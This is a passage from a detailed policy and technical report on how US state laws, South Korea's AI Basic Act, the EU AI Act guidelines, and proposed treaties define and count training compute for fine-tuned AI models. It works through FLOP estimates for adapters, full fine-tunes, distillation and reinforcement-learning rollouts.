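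Under an amendment in the Illinois General Assembly, when an unaffiliated person modifies a frontier model, the original developer does not count as the frontier developer of the new version. The person who modified it does, but only "if that person meets the requirements of this definition". The definition itself was unclear, so the clause clarifies less than it could. The engrossed bill, the version a chamber prints after its own amendments, does not contain the clause.

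Illinois law probably still leads to the same result as California's. Training a model "using" a given amount of compute most naturally means using that compute oneself, and the three states' laws share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later.

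### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Under the decree, an AI system is "high-performance" if its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, and its operator may then have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the system's life, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains.

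ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists compute as one of several criteria that a model must meet together. Another is that the system represents the state of the art. ZwillGen gives the compute threshold in operations per second, but it is a total number of operations. In January 2026 the Korean government believed that no existing model met all the criteria, according to a news story reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

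The word "cumulative" suggests that fine-tuning adds to the base model's total, but it doesn't settle whether a company's responsibility depends on that total or only on the compute the company used itself. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticizes the act itself for giving little detail on which companies in the supply chain each duty covers. If only the total matters, fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 FLOP on a thousand examples would be enough to make a company responsible. Someone who tunes such a model and offers it in Korea therefore has more reason to seek legal advice than they would in California.

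### Has Washington displaced the state laws?

The state laws still stand in early December 2026. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were increasingly doing so. Illinois passed its law after the warning, and New York amended its law rather than dropping it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has since opposed each federal attempt to block state AI laws and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them.

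Congress can override these state laws and has considered doing so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A ban worded this way would almost certainly cover the three states' frontier laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

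Congress had stalled on AI legislation by September (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). The November midterm elections made new federal rules more likely, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill still has to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections, though a federal standard could follow.

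One federal rule with lower compute thresholds is in effect, but it regulates investors and places no duties on an American company that fine-tunes a model. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has prohibited certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. Investors must also notify the Treasury of certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn include this rule in their survey of compute thresholds.

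### Three abandoned designs

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set an explicit compute threshold for fine-tuning. According to a 2024 California Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered a new model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and it covered a fine-tune of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Lawmakers later added a second condition for fine-tunes, a cost above $10 million. Anyone whose fine-tune met both conditions became the developer of the new version. A smaller fine-tune counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duty of care extended to it.

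So a single company was always responsible, and anyone modifying a model could work out which one without knowing how much compute the base model had taken. But developers of open-weight models were responsible for fine-tunes they could neither see nor prevent. 3 × 10^25 FLOP is close to a third of the main threshold of 10^26, so for a base model just above that threshold it gives almost the same result as the EU's one-third criterion. For a base model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it would be only 3 per cent of the original compute.

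Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn recount, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, still uses the 10^26 threshold but requires much less of developers. It has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold to US policy. Companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more compute than that, or with more than 10^23 FLOP if they were trained primarily on biological sequences. The order did not explain how to count fine-tuning, which could have mattered at the lower threshold. Suppose a laboratory fine-tuned Kimi K2, which was pretrained with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, on DNA sequences using another 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning would use twice the biological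 threshold but only about 6 per cent of the model's total compute, so the model's training data would still be mostly text. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had to resolve such a case.

The third design was an export rule that the US Commerce Department issued under President Biden in January 2025. It required a licence to send certain model weights (a model's trained parameters) abroad if training them had taken more than 10^26 operations. Weights that anyone could already download were exempt, but a company can fine-tune an open model and keep the new weights private. Requiring a licence for every such model would achieve little, since foreign buyers could download the original and tune it themselves. Exempting all of them would let a company add enormous amounts of training to an open model and export the result freely. A workable rule therefore has to specify how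 much additional training makes a licence necessary. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before most companies had to comply.

### Treaty proposals with much lower limits

Some campaigners want limits 100 to 10,000 times lower than 10^26, because they want to stop the most advanced AI development altogether. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system whose development exceeds an agreed amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has since published a more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under this plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and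 verify the limits by tracking AI chips.

The current draft of the treaty, summarized in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit all training above 10^24. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would have its own cap of 10^23. MIRI chose low figures partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and partly because better algorithms keep reducing the amount.

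The cap on post-training must refer to the additional compute alone. If the base model's compute counted, every fine-tune of Kimi K2 would be illegal, since K2's pretraining took thirty times the cap. A lower limit for post-training than for new models makes sense given the treaty's purpose. Many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP, and a treaty cannot undo that training. Someone who starts from one of them needs far less compute to reach a dangerous capability than someone who trains a model from scratch. A laboratory could therefore spend 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a new model under supervision, but not on improving K2.

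These limits would apply to fine-tunes that companies actually carry out. The table shows how many tokens of full-parameter training would reach each limit, calculated with the 6PD formula.

| Active parameters | 10^22 (monitoring) | 10^23 (post-training ban) | 10^26 (US state laws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 210 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2,100 trillion |
| 32 billion | 52 billion | 520 billion | 520 trillion |
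| 104 billion | 16 billion | 160 billion | 160 trillion |

Meta used 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune its 32-billion-parameter coding model, so that training would need monitoring but remain legal. Continued pretraining of a model that size on a trillion tokens would be illegal if continued pretraining counts as post-training. A company that trains the same model on 10 million tokens of its own documents would use about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the monitoring threshold.

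The draft treaty also covers any cluster of chips with the computing capacity of 16 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and six months to reach the post-training ban's threshold of 10^23. A slightly smaller cluster would take only slightly longer, and the treaty's rules on clusters would not apply to it.

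No government has adopted any of these proposals. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, presents itself as an illustration by people who are not policymakers. A treaty that both the United States and China would sign seems unlikely, but it is the only kind of rule here under which someone could break the law by fine-tuning with too much compute.

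### The rules compared

| Rule | Number (FLOP) | How it counts fine-tuning | Whose compute counts | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Added to the base's total | The developer's own, on the better reading | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 | Added to the base's total | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
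| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Over 10^26 | Added to the base's total | Probably the developer's own | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 or more, with other criteria | Apparently added, as the total is "cumulative" | Unclear | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| US Treasury investment rule | Over 10^25 (ban), 10^24 (ban, biological data), 10^23 (notification) | No separate threshold | The duties fall on investors | In effect since January 2025 |
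| New York, original RAISE Act | Over 10^26 and $100 million; $5 million if distilled | No clause on fine-tuning | Developers that spent over $100 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | Over 10^26 and $100 million; fine-tunes from 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | Counted separately | The modifier's own; below the line, the original developer is responsible | Vetoed in September 2024 |
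| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Not specified | The company training the model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export rule on model weights | Over 10^26 | Public weights exempt; private fine-tunes of them a special case | The duties fell on exporters | Rescission announced in May 2025 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Over 10^22 (monitoring), 10^23 (post-training ban), 10^24 (ban on all training) | Capped separately | Whoever does the training | Proposal only |

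## What counts towards a fine-tune's total?

The 6PD formula covers one training run, but a fine-tuning project usually uses compute for other work too. A team may generate its own training examples, discard most of them, train a second model to grade the rest, abandon a trial run or two, and test the result. The final training run can easily use less compute than this other work, so the total depends heavily on which activities count.

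The US state laws name the kinds of training to include but give no further detail. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out detailed official rules.

### Two definitions

Annex A.1 defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a systemic-risk model, it is the cumulative compute, which as a general rule the Commission takes to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Providers also use the cumulative count to check whether a model has become a systemic-risk model, so they may therefore need the first definition for the 10^23 threshold and the second for the 10^25 threshold, even for the same model.

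The one-third criterion compares a modification's compute with its base model's, but the guidelines do not specify which definition of compute applies to the modification. The sensible reading is that the base model's definition applies to both, because dividing a wide count by a narrow one would mean very little.

Beyond the training run itself, the cumulative count takes in three things:

- **Private synthetic data.** If a model generated training text that is not publicly accessible, the compute for generating it counts, including the text that the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count.
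- **Merged parameters.** Some developers average the parameters of several trained models to make a new one. The training of all the merged models counts.
- **Starting parameters.** If training began from an existing model, that model's training counts.

The last of these cannot apply to the modification's compute in the one-third comparison. If it did, every fine-tune's total would include all of its base model's training compute, and so would exceed 100 per cent of that compute.

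The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out of the cumulative count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public text
- evaluations and adversarial testing
- experiments that helped only because people learned from them, including failed attempts at making synthetic data
- training the teacher model used in distillation
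- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which developers sometimes calculate twice to save memory

The Commission excludes the compute for *training* a teacher or reward model, but its list of exclusions doesn't mention the compute for *running* one. Grading ten billion tokens with a reward model takes a lot of compute, and the grades improve the fine-tuned model, so that compute probably counts under the general rule.

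The exclusion for public data, by contrast, may cover too much. The annex does not specify who must have generated the data or when it must have become public. A company could generate a dataset, train on it, upload it to a public website, and then argue that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. If the company published only the samples it kept, it is unclear whether the compute used to generate the discarded ones would count.

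### Measuring the operations

Annex A.2 lets providers choose their own method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A company that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP is within that margin even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. The margin is for honest uncertainty, so providers may not subtract 30 per cent from their best estimate to stay under a threshold. They must also document their assumptions.

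The hardware method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second and U is their utilisation. If a company fine-tunes a model on 64 H100s for ten days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 64 × 864,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4, or about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Every operation counts equally, whatever the numerical precision. Developers often train with shorter, less precise numbers because halving the length typically doubles a chip's speed. The figure of 989 trillion is the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the same 64 chips would complete about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP in ten days. A company that forgot to change H would report half the true figure, far outside the margin. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends the same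 rule in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, on the grounds that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations.

A compute estimate can be a third too high if the utilisation figure, U, comes from the chips' own counters. Those counters include recomputed operations, and recomputing every activation repeats the forward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

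Many modifiers need only an upper bound on their compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a proposal for giving cloud companies a role in AI regulation, points out that a customer's total compute use is an upper bound on the compute used for any single job. Eight H100s running at their 16-bit peak for a year would complete 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a quarter of the compute at which a modifier of Kimi K2 becomes a provider, so a company with only those eight chips could skip the rest of the annex.

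The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each full pass. The Commission offers 6PD as a shortcut for "some dense" large language models, and a footnote says a model is large enough if its parameter count is well above a twelfth of the length of the text in tokens. This looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, compared a twelfth of the text length with the width of the model's layers, not its parameter count. Any model with a billion parameters meets the Commission's condition, even on texts of 131,072 tokens, where 6PD could miss over half the total because it leaves out attention.

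The two methods often disagree even when people apply them properly. In a study for the EU's research service, Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They wanted developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean. The Commission asks for only one, so a company near a threshold can pick the method that suits it.

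### Mixture-of-experts models

The annex has no formula for a mixture of experts, since its 6PD shortcut covers only dense models. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, had defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass", which would have made the formula work for a mixture of experts too.

Active parameters are almost certainly still the right count under the final text, because the general method covers only operations actually performed. Erben and colleagues recommend the same. Still, a compliance officer who copies the formula without the word "dense" will get a very different number. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with K2's dimensions on 10 billion tokens:

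- with 32 billion active parameters, 6PD gives 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP
- with all 1.04 trillion parameters, it gives 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP

If the modifier makes the same mistake on both sides of the one-third comparison, the ratio stays the same. The mistake can change the outcome when the figure is compared with a fixed number. Here, the wrong figure is above the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for ordinary models whose compute is unknown, while the right figure is one-seventeenth of that fallback.

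### One job, counted both ways

A company might want to improve a dense model with 32 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the base model took 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The company uses the model to generate 10 billion tokens of worked solutions. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scores all the solutions, and the company trains on the best 1 billion tokens. It keeps the data private. The company also trains the reward model on 500 million tokens, abandons a trial run after 200 million tokens and generates 100 million tokens in tests.

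| Step | FLOP | Narrow count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 10 billion tokens | 6.4 × 10^20 | No | Yes |
| Grading them | 1.6 × 10^20 | No | Probably |
| Training on 1 billion kept tokens | 1.9 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputing activations in that run | 6.4 × 10^19 | No | No |
| Abandoned trial run | 3.8 × 10^19 | No | No |
| Training the reward model | 2.4 × 10^19 | No | No |
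| Testing | 6.4 × 10^18 | No | No |
| **Total** | **1.1 × 10^21** | **1.9 × 10^20** | **9.9 × 10^20** |

The base is an ordinary model, so the narrow count applies and the modification totals 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. If the Commission had designated the base as a systemic-risk model, the cumulative count would apply and the same work would total five times as much. The chips performed more operations than either count includes, so an estimate taken directly from the cloud invoice would be too high.

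The company's narrow total is about 3,300 times too small to reach the threshold, and its cumulative total is about 650 times too small. To check the model against 10^25, the company would add the base model's training compute. The sum would still be 1.9 × 10^24, because the fine-tune adds only 0.05 per cent.

### Do rollouts count under the narrow definition?

The narrow count was easy in that example because the company finished its dataset before it began training. In reinforcement learning, generation and training alternate, so each batch of rollouts comes from a model that the previous batch has changed. The annex does not mention rollouts, and whether generating one "directly" contributes to a parameter update is open to interpretation.

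The layout of the annex is a reason to leave out the compute used to generate training data. The Commission discusses generated data only under the cumulative count, which suggests that making training data is separate from updating parameters. On this view, only the forward and backward passes of the update itself count as direct.

Erben and colleagues make the case for including them. They propose counting all computation "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is nearly the same phrase the Commission uses. They read this to include work that depends on the model's current state and has little value for training any other model, such as reinforcement-learning loops. A finished dataset does not fit that description, because someone else could reuse it.

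They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while updating the network on that move took about 10^11. If only the updates counted, the total would leave out about 99.8 per cent of the compute.

Discarded rollouts add a further complication. Under the cumulative count, discarded samples clearly count. But Erben and colleagues would allow developers to exclude outputs that never feed into a parameter update, which seems to cover rollouts that the developer drops. If the company in the example had produced its 10 billion tokens as rollouts and learned from 1 billion, its narrow total, leaving the grading aside, could be any of three figures:

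- 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, if only the updates count
- 2.6 × 10^20, if the rollouts it learned from count too
- 8.3 × 10^20, if every rollout counts

It seems better to count at least the rollouts that the model learned from. The update cannot happen without them, and the two definitions would still differ, because the narrow one would exclude a dataset prepared in advance. But the Erben study is not official Commission guidance, and a company relying on either reading has no official statement to cite.

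Whether all rollouts count could matter for very large reinforcement-learning runs. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one. If all rollouts count, generation alone therefore brings a modifier to a third of the base model's training compute once its rollouts contain as many tokens as the base model was trained on, which for K2 was 15.5 trillion. A modifier approaching that scale would be wise to count everything.

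### Where other proposals differ from the annex

Erben and colleagues would treat private synthetic data more leniently than the Commission does. They recommend leaving out the compute used to generate any reusable dataset, public or private, so the invented job would stay at 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP under their rules. One reason is fairness between a company that generates its data and a company that buys it. Another is that an auditor looking at a dataset can hardly tell which parts a model wrote, let alone which model. They concede that their recommendation fits poorly with Recital 111 of the Act, which names synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

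The Commission was probably bound by that recital, but it did not solve the problem of bought data. A buyer may not know which model wrote the text or how much the seller threw away. In the consultation draft, the AI Office acknowledged this and allowed reasonable estimates. The final annex omits that passage, so buyers have only the general 30 per cent margin, which helps little if the seller discarded nine samples in ten.

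For merged models, Erben and colleagues would count a shared base model once and then add the compute used separately for each version. The annex has no such instruction. If someone averages four light fine-tunes of Kimi K2, counting K2's pretraining once gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting it four times gives 1.2 × 10^25, which triggers a presumption of systemic risk. Counting it four times is absurd because the pretraining happened only once, but the annex would be better if it ruled this out.

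It is also unclear whether merging models can make someone a provider. Averaging two models takes seconds on an ordinary computer. But if the compute used to train the model merged in counts as "used for the modification", a hobbyist who averages two models that took equal compute to train has modified one of them using 100 per cent of its original training compute. The merging rule is part of the cumulative count, so a hobbyist who merges ordinary models probably doesn't become a provider.

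For a mixture of experts assembled from existing models, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component's compute instead of the sum. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule on starting parameters seems to give 10^26. They believe that combining models adds little to what the best of them can already do, but admit that a developer could exploit their method to hide compute.

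The Frontier Model Forum is closer to the annex. It too leaves out recomputation and abandoned branches, and it would combine the compute of separately trained models only if the developer then trained them together. It is stricter about accuracy, accepting shortcuts only if they change the total by less than 5 per cent. The consultation draft had the same 5 per cent rule. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asked about them.

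These differences matter to a modifier who looks up a base model's compute in a public database. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, notes that Epoch's own totals leave out synthetic data. It estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount, took about 25 per cent as much compute as pretraining. A model built the same way and listed at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have a cumulative total of about 1.06 × 10^25, assuming the data stayed private. The law would presume that this model poses systemic risk, even though its listed compute is below the threshold.

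### A chain of modifiers

Several developers often fine-tune an open-weight model in turn. For example, one adds a language, a second trains the result on medical text, and a third trains it to use software tools. The guidelines have no rule for adding together the compute used at each stage.

How much each successive modifier may add before becoming a provider depends on whether "original model" means the first developer's release or the version the modifier received. The guidelines leave this open. Suppose the first developer used C FLOP and two modifiers have each added 30 per cent to the total they received, bringing it to 1.69 × C. If the original is the first release, a third modifier becomes a provider by adding more than 0.33 × C. If it is the version received, the third modifier can add up to 0.56 × C without becoming one. The second reading lets later modifiers add more compute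 the more the model has already been modified, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the test. It also requires them to know how much compute everyone before them used.

The AI Office's draft would have covered most such chains. It set the thresholds for modifications at a third of the fixed ones, so anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have become the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model. A second rule, for systemic risk, applied when the base model was below 10^25 FLOP but the base and modification together exceeded it. Modifiers would then have taken on the safety duties if they knew the base model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The stated reason was that nobody would otherwise have assessed the model's systemic risks.

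If five companies fine-tuned Kimi K2 in turn, starting from 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and each added 30 per cent to the total compute of the version it received, the fifth would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the draft guidelines, that fifth company would have been the provider of a systemic-risk model. The final guidelines drop this rule without explaining why. If each company measures its own compute against that of the version it received, none of the five is a provider.

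A single company can raise the same problem by fine-tuning in stages. If it adds 20 per cent in March and another 20 per cent in September, the work could be treated as one modification of 40 per cent or as two that are each too small to count. Few regulators would accept the second reading, and the Commission could fall back on its broader test of significant change.

### Distillation from a much larger teacher

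Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model of 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens generated by Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters. The fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the text takes 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, over four times as much. Pretraining K3 took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about two thousand times as much as the fine-tuning.

For an ordinary student model, the narrow count is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the text is private, the cumulative count also includes the compute used to generate it, for a total of 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Neither count includes K3's pretraining. Using the text also does not make the company a modifier of K3, because the company changed the student's parameters, not K3's.

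Some distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of finished text. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce these probabilities, since they treat this step as part of the training loop. It is unclear whether this compute counts under the Commission's narrow definition, as it is for rollouts.

The annex's most important exclusion is the teacher's training, because much of the student's new ability comes from the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. A compute count that leaves out the teacher's training will make such models look far less capable than they are.

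But including the teacher's compute would cause worse problems. A large model can teach thousands of small ones, and all of its training compute would count towards each one's total. Under the Commission's 10^25 threshold, any small model that learned from a big enough teacher would be presumed to have systemic risk, even if its abilities were modest. Counting only a share of the teacher's compute would be fairer, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of it is reflected in the student. If the teacher is a closed model, the company doing the fine-tuning usually doesn't know how much compute was used to train it.

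But when a provider distils its own model, section 2.2 of the guidelines counts that work as part of the original model's lifecycle. A provider that distils a small version of its systemic-risk model therefore seems to have the same duties for the small model as for the large one. An outsider who trained an equally capable model on the large model's outputs would not inherit those duties.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's API

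When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the provider made the modification, based partly on who controls the parameters. The one-third criterion applies to the fine-tuning only if the customer made the modification.

The customer would struggle to calculate the total. It knows how many tokens it submitted, but it rarely knows a closed model's parameter count, so it cannot use 6PD. It cannot use the hardware method either, because it has no information about the chips. The provider has all of this information.

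Another reason to treat the provider as the modifier when it keeps the parameters is that the customer may be unable to meet a modifier's duties. If the customer were the modifier and somehow used more than a third of the compute of a systemic-risk base model, it would have to protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack, without having access to either. This argument is weaker for services that let customers download the tuned parameters and run them elsewhere.

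If the jobs do count towards the provider's total, the annex leaves open whether to add them together. Suppose 10,000 customers each fine-tune a model with 32 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens. Each job takes 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, for a total of 1.9 × 10^22. Adding them makes little technical sense, since each customer's version results only from the base model's training and that customer's own fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best version of each model in a set period, such as six months. Even the full sum is less than one per cent of Kimi K2's pretraining compute, so the question would matter only to a provider whose model was already almost at 10^25 FLOP.

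## How much compute do adapter and full-parameter fine-tunes use?

Training a LoRA adapter takes about two thirds as much arithmetic as training the whole model, even though an adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters often has fewer than 50 million of its own.

### Why adapters save only a third of the arithmetic

A language model keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA adds to each matrix W the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

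W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed number that scales the adapter's effect. If W has N rows and N columns, then B has N rows and R columns, and A has R rows and N columns. N is usually several thousand, while R, called the rank, might be 16.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives the compute needed to train this arrangement. For each token and each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does the three calculations behind 6PD: running the forward pass, passing the error back, and working out the change to W. Each takes about N² multiplications and as many additions. With an adapter, W never changes, so the third calculation isn't needed. The first two are still needed because the layer has no output without W, and the error has to travel back through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers.

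Training A and B adds a little work. The total is 2N² + 6NR multiply-and-add pairs, against 3N² for full fine-tuning, and the ratio between them is 2/3 + 2R/N. With N at 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is 67 per cent. A rank of 256, which is unusually high, raises it to 79 per cent. For most adapters, then,

C ≈ 4 × P × D

where P is still the number of active parameters in the base model. A modifier who put the adapter's own parameter count into 6PD would be badly wrong. For a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, the answer would be about 120 times too low. Using 6PD with the base model's parameters overstates the total by half. That is harmless for someone far below a threshold, though it falls just outside the 30 per cent accuracy the Commission asks for.

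People who train adapters often recompute activations, which brings the number of operations the chip performs back up to about six per parameter per token. The Commission excludes recomputation, so the figure to report is still 4PD.

Suppose a company trains an adapter for a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, or very roughly 15,000 pages:

4 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP

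Training the adapter would take one H100 about two hours at 40 per cent utilisation. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, is a suitable base. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, so training the 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The adapter adds 0.00004 per cent to that total, and the company could repeat the job 750,000 times before it had used a third of the base model's compute.

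### What adapters do save

The main advantage of an adapter is that it saves memory. To train all of a model's parameters, a chip must hold the parameters, a gradient for each one (the direction and size of the change it needs), and usually two running averages of past gradients. Developers often store the gradients and averages in a more precise format that takes more memory.

The 70-billion-parameter model's parameters take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In full training, gradients and running averages at 32 bits add 840 gigabytes. The total is 980 gigabytes, which requires at least thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s before allowing any memory for the text. An adapter needs gradients and averages only for its own small matrices, so its total stays close to 140 gigabytes. Full training therefore takes about seven times as much memory as adapter training, but only one and a half times as much arithmetic.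 According to Thinking Machines, full training usually needs around ten times as many chips as running the model, while adapter training needs only slightly more than running it.

Storing the frozen parameters at lower precision saves even more memory. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers (2023) stored them at 4 bits each and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. The best resulting chatbot took 24 hours to train. Even at an A100's peak speed, the chip would have completed only 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP in that time.

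*AQLoRA* (2026) reports memory use for a recent method of the same kind. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary 16-bit adapter used 19.1 gigabytes of memory at its peak, close to the limit of a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. The 4-bit version used 10.6 gigabytes and reached the same accuracy. At 14 billion parameters, the 16-bit model alone doesn't fit on such a card, while the 4-bit methods needed only 12 to 14 gigabytes to train. The FLOP total barely changes, however, because the parameters still take part in the same multiplications. Many more people can therefore fine-tune large models than could in 2022, but counting the operations in each job would reveal almost none of that increase.

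### How large an adapter job could get

Real adapter jobs can be much larger than 10 million tokens. Baseten (2025), which sells computing services for AI models, tested adapters for a clinical scribe, a model that turns medical conversations into notes. Its largest dataset had 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, or about 180 million tokens. One pass through that dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model would take 5.0 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.001% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 70B.

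Training an adapter takes 4 FLOP per model parameter per token, while pretraining takes 6. Adapter training would therefore have to use half as many tokens as pretraining to reach a third of its compute. For a Llama 3.1 model, that is 7.5 trillion tokens.

Training an adapter on 7.5 trillion tokens would also make little sense, because anyone with enough chips to do it would train the whole model instead. Thinking Machines found that adapters covering all the layers learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Earlier research suggests a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and typical training text carries around 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 700 million parameters, so it could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. This is a cautious estimate of the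 adapter's limit, since useful learning requires less than memorising, but 7.5 trillion tokens is more than 5,000 times as much.

### Supervised fine-tunes of the whole model

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from finished examples of good answers. Training every parameter of a model with 32 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP

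If the model is Kimi K2, the fine-tune used about 0.0006 per cent as much compute as pretraining. An adapter would have reduced the total to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which would have required less chip time but made no difference to whether the fine-tune reached a regulatory threshold.

Many published fine-tunes are smaller than that. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length, using 1,000 worked problems. The problems came to 4.7 million tokens and the model went through them five times, so D is 23.5 million and 6PD gives 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The token count includes the questions because the model had to process them, even though the team calculated the error only on the answers. The training raised the model's score on a competition mathematics test from 27 to 50 per cent.

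The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At peak speed those chips would have completed 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, so their utilisation was about 18 per cent. A modifier who estimated compute from the chip time and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would have reported more than twice the right figure. Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 per cent describes large training runs, and a half-hour job can fall well outside it.

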